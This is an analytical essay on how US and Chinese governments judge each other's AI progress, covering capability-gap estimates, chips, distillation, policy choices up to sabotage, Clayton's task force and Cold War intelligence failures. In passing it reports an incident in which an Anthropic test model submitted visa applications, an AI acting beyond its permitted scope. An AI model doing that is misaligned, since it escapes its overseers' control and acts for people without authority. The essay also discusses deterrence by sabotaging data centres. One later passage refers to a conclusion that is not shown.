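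Even undisputed scores can give two answers when a gap in points is converted into months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. But Epoch AI also calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models improved unusually fast in 2026. An official could choose either one to make the gap look smaller or larger.

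Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at only 2.7 percent, using ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The zero point on rating scales like Arena's and CAISI's is arbitrary, and the percentage gap depends on where it is set. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4's 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI had added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would have been 20 percent, with no change in either model. On Arena, where the top models score around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is close to a tie in how much people like the answers, but it doesn't measure how well the models do a long programming job.

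Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, found a gap of 6 percent between Chinese and American models in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported a new low of about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These reports can all be accurate, because the percentages compare existing models, while Ahmed was looking ahead to the effects of tighter American controls on chips and on copying.

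Most careful estimates for 2026 put the best released Chinese models four to nine months behind the best released American ones. That is enough to reject claims that China has overtaken the United States in released models or is years behind. But the range is too wide to show whether the lag changed by a month or two, and officials and newspapers often announce changes of that size.

### Chips and soldiers

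China trails the United States by much more in computing capacity than in model quality. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. They estimated from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

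Two buildings are too small a sample for comparing two countries, so chip production is also useful evidence. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. By this measure, Huawei's output is roughly one twenty-fifth of that of Nvidia, the leading American designer. This overstates China's disadvantage because Chinese companies also use chips from other makers, including Nvidia.

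Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories probably stay so close with so few chips through a combination of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computers in other countries and copying from American models. He also said that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, while the four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

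Computing capacity matters for a decision about drastic action. If two countries had equally good models but one had a tenth of the other's capacity, it could run only about a tenth as many copies at once for research or hacking. A president who heard only that China was six months behind would miss this difference.

Remler argues that, when assessing military use, the government should ask what Chinese systems can already do rather than how far behind they are. A model that could carry out a cyber campaign by itself would be dangerous even if an American model could do it better. He thinks rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

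That is a good argument against relying on the lag alone, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how an army uses a model either. According to Huxiu's summary of the same report, Chinese models can already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but their power needs and slow responses have kept them from wide military deployment. The government needs intelligence reporting to find out whether a particular unit uses one, and for what.

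### What outsiders cannot see

CAISI measures the lag between released models, which leaves out models that companies are still testing or have decided to keep to themselves. If American companies held a finished model for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies held theirs for one, an eight-month lag between released models would mean an eleven-month lag between finished ones. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the lag between finished models would be shorter than the lag between released ones.

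A test also cannot show how a model got its abilities. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. In a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on abilities extracted from American models. They also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Part of the report is classified, so outsiders cannot examine all the evidence.

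Chan agreed that the copying was serious but told Congress that it did not fully explain China's progress. He said that distillation can improve a model only so far and that American researchers recognize real innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers.

Who is right makes little difference to what a Chinese model can do today, since a copied skill can be as useful as an original one, but it matters a lot for forecasts. If the House chairmen are right, China should fall further behind once American companies stop the copying, while Chan's view implies a smaller effect. Copying might also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, which would leave fewer good answers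 to copy.

A secret project is the hardest thing to rule out. If analysts report that they see no secret Chinese project to build superintelligence, a president who wants to wait may conclude that none exists, while one who already wants to act may conclude that China has hidden it well. Team B drew the second kind of conclusion when nobody had found a Soviet submarine detector.

Which reading is more reasonable depends on how likely the analysts were to notice such a project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start with a 10 percent chance that China has one. If it would need an enormous new data center, which satellites would spot nine times out of ten, finding nothing should lower the chance to about 1 percent. If a small team could work inside an existing commercial data center, where analysts would discover it only one time in five, finding nothing should lower the chance only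 to about 8 percent.

Analysts can also look at what Chinese leaders seem to want. Chan testified that their goal is to spread AI through the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building it. His evidence makes a crash program to build AGI less likely but doesn't rule one out, because governments change their plans. An analyst who dismissed that evidence as a cover story would be treating it the way the CIA treated Iraq's explanation of its aluminum tubes.

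Analysts would give the president a more useful sentence by describing their search as well as its result. They might write that they looked for a new data center big enough for such a project and would very likely have seen one, but could easily have missed a secret team inside an existing company.

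## Which decisions rest on these assessments, and who gains from which answer?

A president who learns that analysts could easily have missed a secret Chinese project still has to decide how to respond. The options range from restricting chip sales to bombing a data center, and each depends on different facts about Chinese AI. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe.

| Decision | The fact it mainly depends on | How hard it is to undo |
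|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Whether a shortage of chips is holding Chinese laboratories back | The government can lift controls quickly, but China may have built up its own chip industry by then |
| A crash national program | Whether China is racing to build human-level AI | Congress can cut the budget, but rivals may already have started programs of their own |
| Refusal of a pause | How much of its lead the United States would lose, and whether it could catch China cheating | The president can change his mind, unless the race has already caused a disaster |
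| Control over American laboratories | Whether private companies would lose the race or let China steal their models | The government can return control, but staff who quit may not come back |
| Sabotage or force | Whether China is about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it | Nobody can undo it |

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Trump loosened the rules in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. By July 2026 Congress was preparing bills to tighten the rules, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

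The capability lag cannot settle the argument over the controls, because either side can cite any figure in its favor. If Chinese models are six months behind, opponents can say the controls have failed, and supporters can say China would have caught up without them. If the lag is two years, supporters can say the controls work, and opponents can say China is too weak to worry about.

Better evidence would show what Chinese laboratories would do with more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His remark is relevant, though he had an interest in seeing the ban lifted.

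### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and to give their supplies the highest defense priority.

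Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said when the report came out that China was "racing towards AGI." The report described China's heavy investment in AI and its ambition to lead the world in it. That is good evidence of competition, but a country can want the best AI industry without trying to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report and found little support for the claim of a race. Chan's 2026 testimony about Beijing's goals also counts against that claim.

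The commission was not an intelligence agency, so Directive 203 did not require it to state a likelihood, describe its sources or consider other explanations for what China was doing. If the claim about a race was wrong, an American crash program might have made it true by persuading Chinese leaders that they needed one too.

### Refusing a pause

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier model development. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), leaders at OpenAI and Google also backed a coordinated slowdown, but Trump refused, citing competition with China. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump portrayed the campaign as a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China.

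Trump's objection is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and stop for six months while Chinese companies continue. The lead could shrink to two months if Chinese companies kept up their pace without new American models to learn from. If copying American models accounts for half of China's progress, and the pause leaves nothing new to copy, China would gain only about three months. The slowdown would probably take a while to appear, since Chinese companies could keep copying existing models.

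It is hard to argue both that China depends on copying and that an American pause would give it the lead, because the more China depends on copying, the less it would gain from a pause. The two claims can still both be true.

Amodei said in December that he would support an American pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Under such an agreement, the size of the lead would matter less than whether American intelligence could detect a forbidden training run. The president would not learn whether it could from an estimate that covered only the lead.

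### Control over American laboratories

A government that fears losing the AI race, or losing its best models to spies, may also want to control its own companies. According to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026), the United States ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew the models but said the government's rationale was wrong.

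The administration does not appear to have published any assessment to justify the order. Two days later, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after what Miller (2026) described as a review of national security concerns in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to the headline of Zafar's (2026) *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, the department had never explained them. In July Helberg, by then an undersecretary of state, said the controls were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

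Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy, because describing a vulnerability can help someone exploit it. But they could have said how likely serious misuse was, how confident they were and what had changed by June 30. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented an attack or punished a company that had annoyed the government.

The case concerned the dangers of an American model rather than the strength of a Chinese one, and it lasted only 18 days. It still shows that the government can take a leading laboratory's best products off the market before outsiders can examine the evidence. A president who wanted to seize a laboratory because China was supposedly about to overtake it would need a stronger legal and political justification, but would not have to publish an intelligence estimate.

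### Sabotage and force

The most discussed argument about sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published in March 2025. They argued against a Manhattan Project for AI because they expected rivals to sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They thought the threat of sabotage could deter every major power from bidding for dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack, and they called this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." Rivals' possible responses ranged from spying to covert interference and, at the extreme, military strikes on data centers.

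The argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors depends on good intelligence. A government that overestimates a rival's progress may attack a project that was no threat, and one that underestimates it may act too late to deter anything. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in 2025, noting that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected spies to find out a good deal about rival projects. They may be right, but the spies' raw reports would still have to pass through analysts and leaders, as the reports on Iraq's weapons did.

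### When a probability tips the decision

Simple arithmetic shows why the wording of an estimate can matter so much. Suppose that a rival's project has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that an action costing *C* would prevent the loss. On average, the action saves *p* × *L*, so it pays when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

In an invented case, a president is considering an attack on a foreign data center. His advisers estimate that attacking would do 400 units of harm, mostly through retaliation, and that the loss would be 1,000 if the AI project there succeeded. Attacking is therefore the better choice if the project's chance of success is above 40 percent. In January analysts judge success "unlikely", by which they mean 30 percent, so the expected loss from waiting is 300 and the president waits. In March, after a new report, they change their judgment to "roughly even chance", meaning 50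 percent. The expected loss from waiting rises to 500, and the calculation now favors an attack.

A supervisor who wanted the attack could get it by changing that one phrase. The president could also decide to attack with the phrase unchanged, because "unlikely" covers everything from 20 to 45 percent. If he had read it as 44 percent in January, he would have attacked then.

The model assumes that the attack will work. If it has only a 60 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 67 percent (400 ÷ 600), so a roughly even chance is no longer enough. The model also treats the decision as now or never. If the project needs another year and a second source could report within a month, waiting does little harm and may prevent a terrible mistake. The model omits less drastic options, such as a private warning or a demand for inspections, and the possibility that an attack would convince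 the rival to build the dangerous system faster and in secret.

Directive 203 covers only part of the calculation. Analysts can estimate *p* and how a rival would probably retaliate, but the president decides how bad each outcome would be. Someone who wants action can exaggerate the loss without changing the probability. If a Chinese victory would be 200 times as bad as the cost of an attack, the threshold is half a percent. That is below the lowest band on the directive's scale, so even a judgment of "almost no chance" would justify an attack.

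A president who reasons this way should apply the same reasoning to American systems. If one built in haste also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, that risk could justify a pause, just as the risk from China justifies an attack.

### Who gains when China looks close?

Companies that want fewer rules have often cited Chinese progress. In a March 2025 submission on the government's AI plan, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing." It asked the government to override state AI laws and protect its ability to train models on copyrighted works. It warned that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and Americans could not. A large Chinese advantage in data would matter, but OpenAI was also facing copyright lawsuits that a favorable policy could help it win.

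David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument in January 2025, saying DeepSeek's success showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, promised to oppose policies that could let China gain AI superiority. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and chip export controls.

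Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, so it benefits if export controls appear to have failed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America should win by attracting developers around the world. He has argued that selling American chips abroad keeps those developers dependent on American technology.

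Military suppliers also gain from a close race. Scale AI, which had Pentagon contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win the AI war. Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, when he served on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

### Who gains when China looks far behind?

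Officials responsible for AI policy want credit for an American lead, as Howard Lutnick did after CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek. American companies benefit when customers believe that cheap Chinese models are inferior. People who want a pause also have a motive to accept a high estimate of the lead without checking it, because a long lead makes stopping for a few months look safer.

Some people need both claims, that the United States is ahead and that its lead is shrinking. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies had not copied American models, Seth reported. Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls at the time. A real but shrinking lead is the most useful finding for that purpose, because it suggests that controls can work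 and that the country needs more of them. Anthropic would also gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

Chhabra may still be right. His figure for the present lead agrees with most independent estimates, and Anthropic knows an unusual amount about the copying because it sees the accounts involved. He said the company was closing millions of them a week. But he did not explain how he estimated what the lead would have been without copying, so outsiders have much less reason to trust that number.

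The White House has a similar need, since Trump presents the United States as the world's leader in AI and refuses a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China. Nvidia's sales would benefit both from a close commercial race with China and from the view that selling chips there is harmless. Huang has called China a formidable competitor, but in July 2025 he also said that Americans need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, because it could not rely on them.

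An honest observer could also believe that America is ahead and that its lead is fragile. Asking what finding would change a speaker's recommendation helps distinguish a judgment from a sales pitch. Someone who recommends tighter controls whether the gap shrinks or grows is not basing the recommendation on the gap.

### The intelligence chief's second job

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI, which Trump called the Super Intelligence Force. Its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Other members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and,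 according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying the president wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence". He told the Senate that AI was "not only an opportunity but a threat". After a White House lunch with AI executives in September, he said he didn't think anyone in the room should consider an American pause "a good strategy", according to *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026). AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that he also wants to prevent overregulation.

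#### What the task force has done

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day term, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By February 12, 2027, when that term ends, the task force is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities and settle the government's responsibilities.

The task force's early work has mostly concerned American companies. Clayton and the National Cyber Director are overseeing a voluntary safety accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. Michael is designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its members warned companies not to delay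 reporting such incidents but did not discuss new laws.

Sacks is leading a study of AI risk for the task force. Stan lists its three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with military uses, and "model control and accountability." The list does not include the strength of Chinese AI, although Clayton's opposition to a pause presumably depends on that strength. The task force does not appear to have published its report by early December.

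#### The case for one person in both jobs

Somebody has to compare any estimate of Chinese AI with what American companies can do. Clayton can see secret reports on Chinese laboratories, and through the task force he may also learn about unreleased American models. He is well placed to order the kind of comparison that senators lacked before the 1991 Gulf War.

As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw a body through which the financial industry regulates itself. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, points to this background in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* and expects AI companies to set up a similar body. The task force would then judge whether that body's rules might weaken the United States against China. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports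 that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by mid-October.

#### The conflict with independence from policy

Under the arrangement Nguyen describes, the same person would decide whether a safety rule would make America lose its lead and be responsible for the official estimate of that lead. That is hard to reconcile with Directive 203's standard of political independence, because Clayton now has a public policy preference and a job promoting it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

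The appointment does not seem to break any rule. The 2004 act forbids the DNI to also run the CIA or another intelligence agency and keeps the DNI out of the Executive Office of the President, but it does not bar the DNI from leading a policy group. The directive's limit on second jobs applies to the Analytic Ombuds, not the DNI.

Suppose the National Intelligence Council concluded that China was 15 months behind and that American agencies would probably detect a secret training run. Both findings would weaken the case against a pause. Clayton would have to approve an estimate that undercut what he had told the public, and the analysts would know that while writing it. This could lead them to consider choosing 12 months instead of 15, even if he said nothing to them.

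The United States has had an intelligence chief with strong policy commitments before. William Casey ran Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign, became Director of Central Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet, and championed secret operations in Central America. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Congress in 1987 that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence he received, and he urged Congress to keep intelligence separate from policymaking. His complaint does not prove that Casey's agency distorted any particular estimate, but a secretary of state who distrusts the intelligence will make less use of it even when it is right.

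No public evidence suggests that Clayton has changed an assessment of Chinese AI, and he may have based his opinion of a pause on sound intelligence. But if his office now concludes that a pause would be dangerous, senators who disagree will have a reason to dismiss its estimate, however careful the analysts were.

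## What protects Beijing's assessments of American AI?

China's leaders, like America's, have to judge how strong their rival's AI is, and a mistake could lead them to sabotage an American laboratory, start a secret crash program or reject a pause. Outsiders know much less about what keeps Chinese analysts honest than about the American safeguards, which include senators' freedom to dispute an estimate in public. The closest well-documented case comes from the Soviet Union, whose leaders in the early 1980s ordered their spies to look for signs of a nuclear attack that nobody was planning.

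### The search for a surprise attack

In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB intelligence service, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of KGB officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Andropov announced a program to detect the attack in advance. Its name, RYaN, came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack."

The fear was exaggerated but had real causes, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study by a CIA historian. In early 1981 a KGB computer forecast indicated that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. American aircraft were flying straight at Soviet airspace and turning back at the last minute. That summer 83 American and allied ships slipped past Soviet surveillance into northern waters. The United States was due to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, which the KGB calculated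 could hit Soviet targets in four to six minutes.

Soviet leaders also remembered June 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings and Germany took his army by surprise. Fischer thinks they built RYaN around the worst case so that nobody could repeat Stalin's mistake.

In February 1983, KGB headquarters instructed its London office to watch for a rise in the price of blood, although British donors were not paid, and for mass slaughter of cattle. Officers also counted lighted windows in government buildings at night. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, some involving the White House parking lot. According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence documents, the KGB created 300 posts to process the reports. Some indicators were silly, but the watchers also identified two aircraft from which an American president could command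 a nuclear war.

### Reports that nobody had to believe

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, revealed the program. He said that officers abroad had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it." The reports alarmed headquarters, which had ordered them and then asked for more. His biographer Ben Macintyre wrote in CrimeReads that Andropov had broken the first rule of intelligence, which is never to ask for confirmation of something you already believe.

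Some arithmetic shows how much damage such an order can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet leaders start with a 1 percent chance that an attack is coming. They think an officer would send an alarming report 90 percent of the time if it was, and 10 percent of the time if it was not. Each report then multiplies the odds by nine:

New odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.1)

One report raises the chance from 1 percent to about 8 percent, a second to 45 percent and a third to 88 percent. But officers who must report every alarming sign would send such reports 90 percent of the time in peacetime too. Each report should therefore multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or one, and all three should leave the chance at 1 percent.

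Many intelligence professionals in the Soviet bloc doubted RYaN. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered it a waste of time, but wrote that these orders, like any others, were not open to discussion. He set up a round-the-clock center to carry them out. The KGB's offices abroad were still filing reports every two weeks when the agency canceled RYaN in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

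The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength using 40,000 weighted factors. By 1984 it put Soviet power at 45 percent of America's, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). The model was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that striking first might be justified. A government that feared losing the AI race permanently could use an estimate of how far behind it was in the same way.

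### How dangerous was 1983?

The tension contributed to at least one disaster. In April 1983 American navy planes flew over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific, and Soviet air defenses in the region went on alert. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet commanders apparently mistook it for an American spy plane.

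Two months later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that on November 8 or 9 the KGB sent an urgent telegram reporting a nonexistent alert at American bases and suggesting that the countdown to an attack might have begun. Soviet forces put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, an intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, decided against raising American readiness in response.

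American analysts examined these events in May 1984 and wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The analysts treated most of the talk of war as propaganda. Perroots disagreed, and in January 1989, shortly before retiring, he sent a letter of protest to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had pressed for Team B. John Foster, the physicist who had complained to President Ford about the estimates in 1975, was still a member.

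*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The board concluded that Soviet fear of war had been genuine and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger." It accused American analysts of explaining away facts that did not fit their view. The analysts had known that the United States would not start a war and had assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too.

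This time the board wanted analysts to set out every major explanation, estimate how likely each was, and say how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. It did not ask for a rival team. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation and still have warned that mistaking real fear for propaganda would do the most harm. The method works only if analysts also apply it to reassuring explanations. RYaN's designers concentrated on the danger of missing an attack and gave too little thought to the danger of wrongly expecting one.

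Several historians think the board and later writers exaggerated the danger. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which draws on archives across the former Soviet bloc, traces the story of a near-war almost entirely to Gordievsky's recollections. In July 1981 Andropov told the East Germans that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made. Miles found no sign that Soviet leaders considered a first strike during the exercise, and he notes that the historians who have used Eastern archives most are the most skeptical.

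Jones and colleagues reply by citing the Soviet military's actions. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions to monitor the exercise, and from November 4 to 10 it grounded nearly all other aircraft, probably to keep them ready for combat.

These findings are compatible, since parts of the Soviet military took unusual precautions but no available document shows that the leadership came close to ordering an attack. Miles is most convincing about RYaN's computer system, which was unfinished in 1983. His description of RYaN as a research project fits the human reporting less well, because the KGB's London station had its instructions by February and a former KGB officer in Washington recalled that RYaN material went into the leaders' daily briefings. The loop between orders and reports was therefore probably operating, although nobody has shown that it nearly caused a war. These conclusions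 could change, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

### How reports reach Chinese leaders

In a book that Griffin quotes, the historian Peter Grace writes that an analyst's role in the Soviet bloc was "not to antagonize the party." China is also a one-party state, but its analysts may not behave the same way. No public document shows what Chinese intelligence agencies tell President Xi Jinping about American AI, so any account has to rely on the more visible parts of the system and on older cases.

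The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, oversees the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a large research institute whose scholars publish openly and also write for the leadership. Universities, other institutes and the state news agency Xinhua send leaders restricted bulletins known as internal references. A leader who likes a bulletin may write a comment on it, which officials then treat as an instruction. In a 2015 article in *Asian Survey*, Wen-Hsuan Tsai, a political scientist in Taiwan, described this as a distinctive way of making policy.

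Many Chinese institutes reward scholars whose papers earn such comments. This gives ambitious scholars a reason to write what a leader will want to endorse, though a leader may also value an original warning. Leaders do rely on the bulletins to learn about accidents and corruption that local officials would rather hide. But exposing a county official is safer than telling the country's leader that he has misjudged the United States.

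The worst Chinese example of distorted reporting came in 1958, when local officials competed to report record grain harvests during Mao Zedong's campaign to transform the economy. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tons, when the real figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from the villages based on the inflated figure, which helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him. These were production figures, not intelligence, and Xi's government has far better data, but the case still shows what can happen when officials know which number their leader wants.

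A decade later, Mao benefited from asking for a second opinion. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, the party's official line was that a major war might be close. Mao asked four veteran marshals, all out of favor, to study the question. They reported in July that the Soviet Union was unlikely to launch a large war against China soon, and later suggested using Soviet-American rivalry. Their work helped prepare for Mao's opening to President Nixon.

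The marshals' assessment did not prevent a panic that autumn. Chinese leaders feared that the arrival of Soviet negotiators in Beijing on October 20 would be cover for a surprise attack. They left the capital, and the army dispersed about 940,000 soldiers, according to the Chinese historian Yang Kuisong. The negotiators arrived and no attack followed. The marshals could disagree with the official line because Mao had invited them to, and he remained free to ignore them.

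China has not published anything comparable to Directive 203 or announced an official like the Analytic Ombuds. Its agencies may have internal rules and reviewers that outsiders cannot see. But a Chinese analyst whose complaint failed could not take it to an opposition senator or an independent newspaper, both of which helped expose cases of politicized intelligence in the United States.

### What Chinese leaders and experts say about American AI

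Prominent Chinese figures have often described the United States as ahead. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi told officials to face up to the gaps and redouble their efforts. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's AI work, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the best American ones within three to five years. Like their American counterparts, Tang and Lin had an interest in what they said, because a laboratory short of chips can use a large gap to argue for more support.

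A country can be behind in AI without fearing an American superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that human-level AI was imminent and saw present methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. Like Chan in his testimony to Congress, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the government cared more about spreading AI through the economy, and they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

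If Chinese leaders still think this way, they have less reason to panic about American progress. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were describing advisers from outside, and AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote. A government that expected slow progress could also become more alarmed than others when it changes its mind.

State media mostly accuse Americans of exaggerating the Chinese threat. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) drew on a report in *Wired* about Build American AI, a group linked to the political organization Leading the Future. Marketers working for the group had offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to promote its message about China. In one sample script, the influencer was to warn that China could get "personal data from me and my kids."

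People's Daily Online treated the paid videos as an extension of official policy. It described them as part of the same campaign as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which it called "hysterical." It argued that "threat inflation" helped American companies avoid regulation and helped the government justify export controls.

Part of the accusation is fair, since American companies do cite China when they lobby for looser rules. But the article offered no evidence that the intelligence agencies or CAISI had coordinated with the influencers, and it ignored CAISI's findings in DeepSeek's favor. A propaganda article also cannot show what Chinese leaders believe in private. American analysts faced the same difficulty in 1984, when they had to decide whether Soviet talk of war expressed real fear.

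### How each side's estimate feeds the other

American companies make many of their boldest claims in public, where Chinese analysts can easily collect them. As The Wire China noted, chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman have predicted human-level AI within a few years and warned of disaster if China gets there first. A Chinese analyst who takes such a prediction as inside knowledge of an approaching breakthrough could cause a false alarm, while one who dismisses it as a sales pitch to investors and Congress could cause China to miss a real advance.

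Government actions are just as easy to misread. An analyst with a RYaN-style checklist could count the American proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, the June 2026 order against Anthropic and the Super Intelligence Force as signs of a secret drive for dominance. But the proposal came from an advisory commission, the order lasted 18 days, and the task force has mostly dealt with American companies.

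Suppose Chinese leaders accept his conclusion. They move their best researchers into a secret project and tell laboratories to stop publishing. American analysts correctly report that China has become more secretive and is working faster. The United States speeds up in response, which seems to confirm the first Chinese report. By then, analysts on both sides are describing a real race, although it began with a mistake.

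Good sourcing and careful probabilities might not reveal the mistake, because the American report would be accurate. Analysts would also have to ask whether China was reacting to the United States, a question that is easy to overlook when an estimate covers only the foreign side. Fischer notes that the May 1984 estimate admitted that nobody had compared Soviet and American military moves in detail. Analysts suspected that American exercises had affected Soviet behavior but could not establish the connection.

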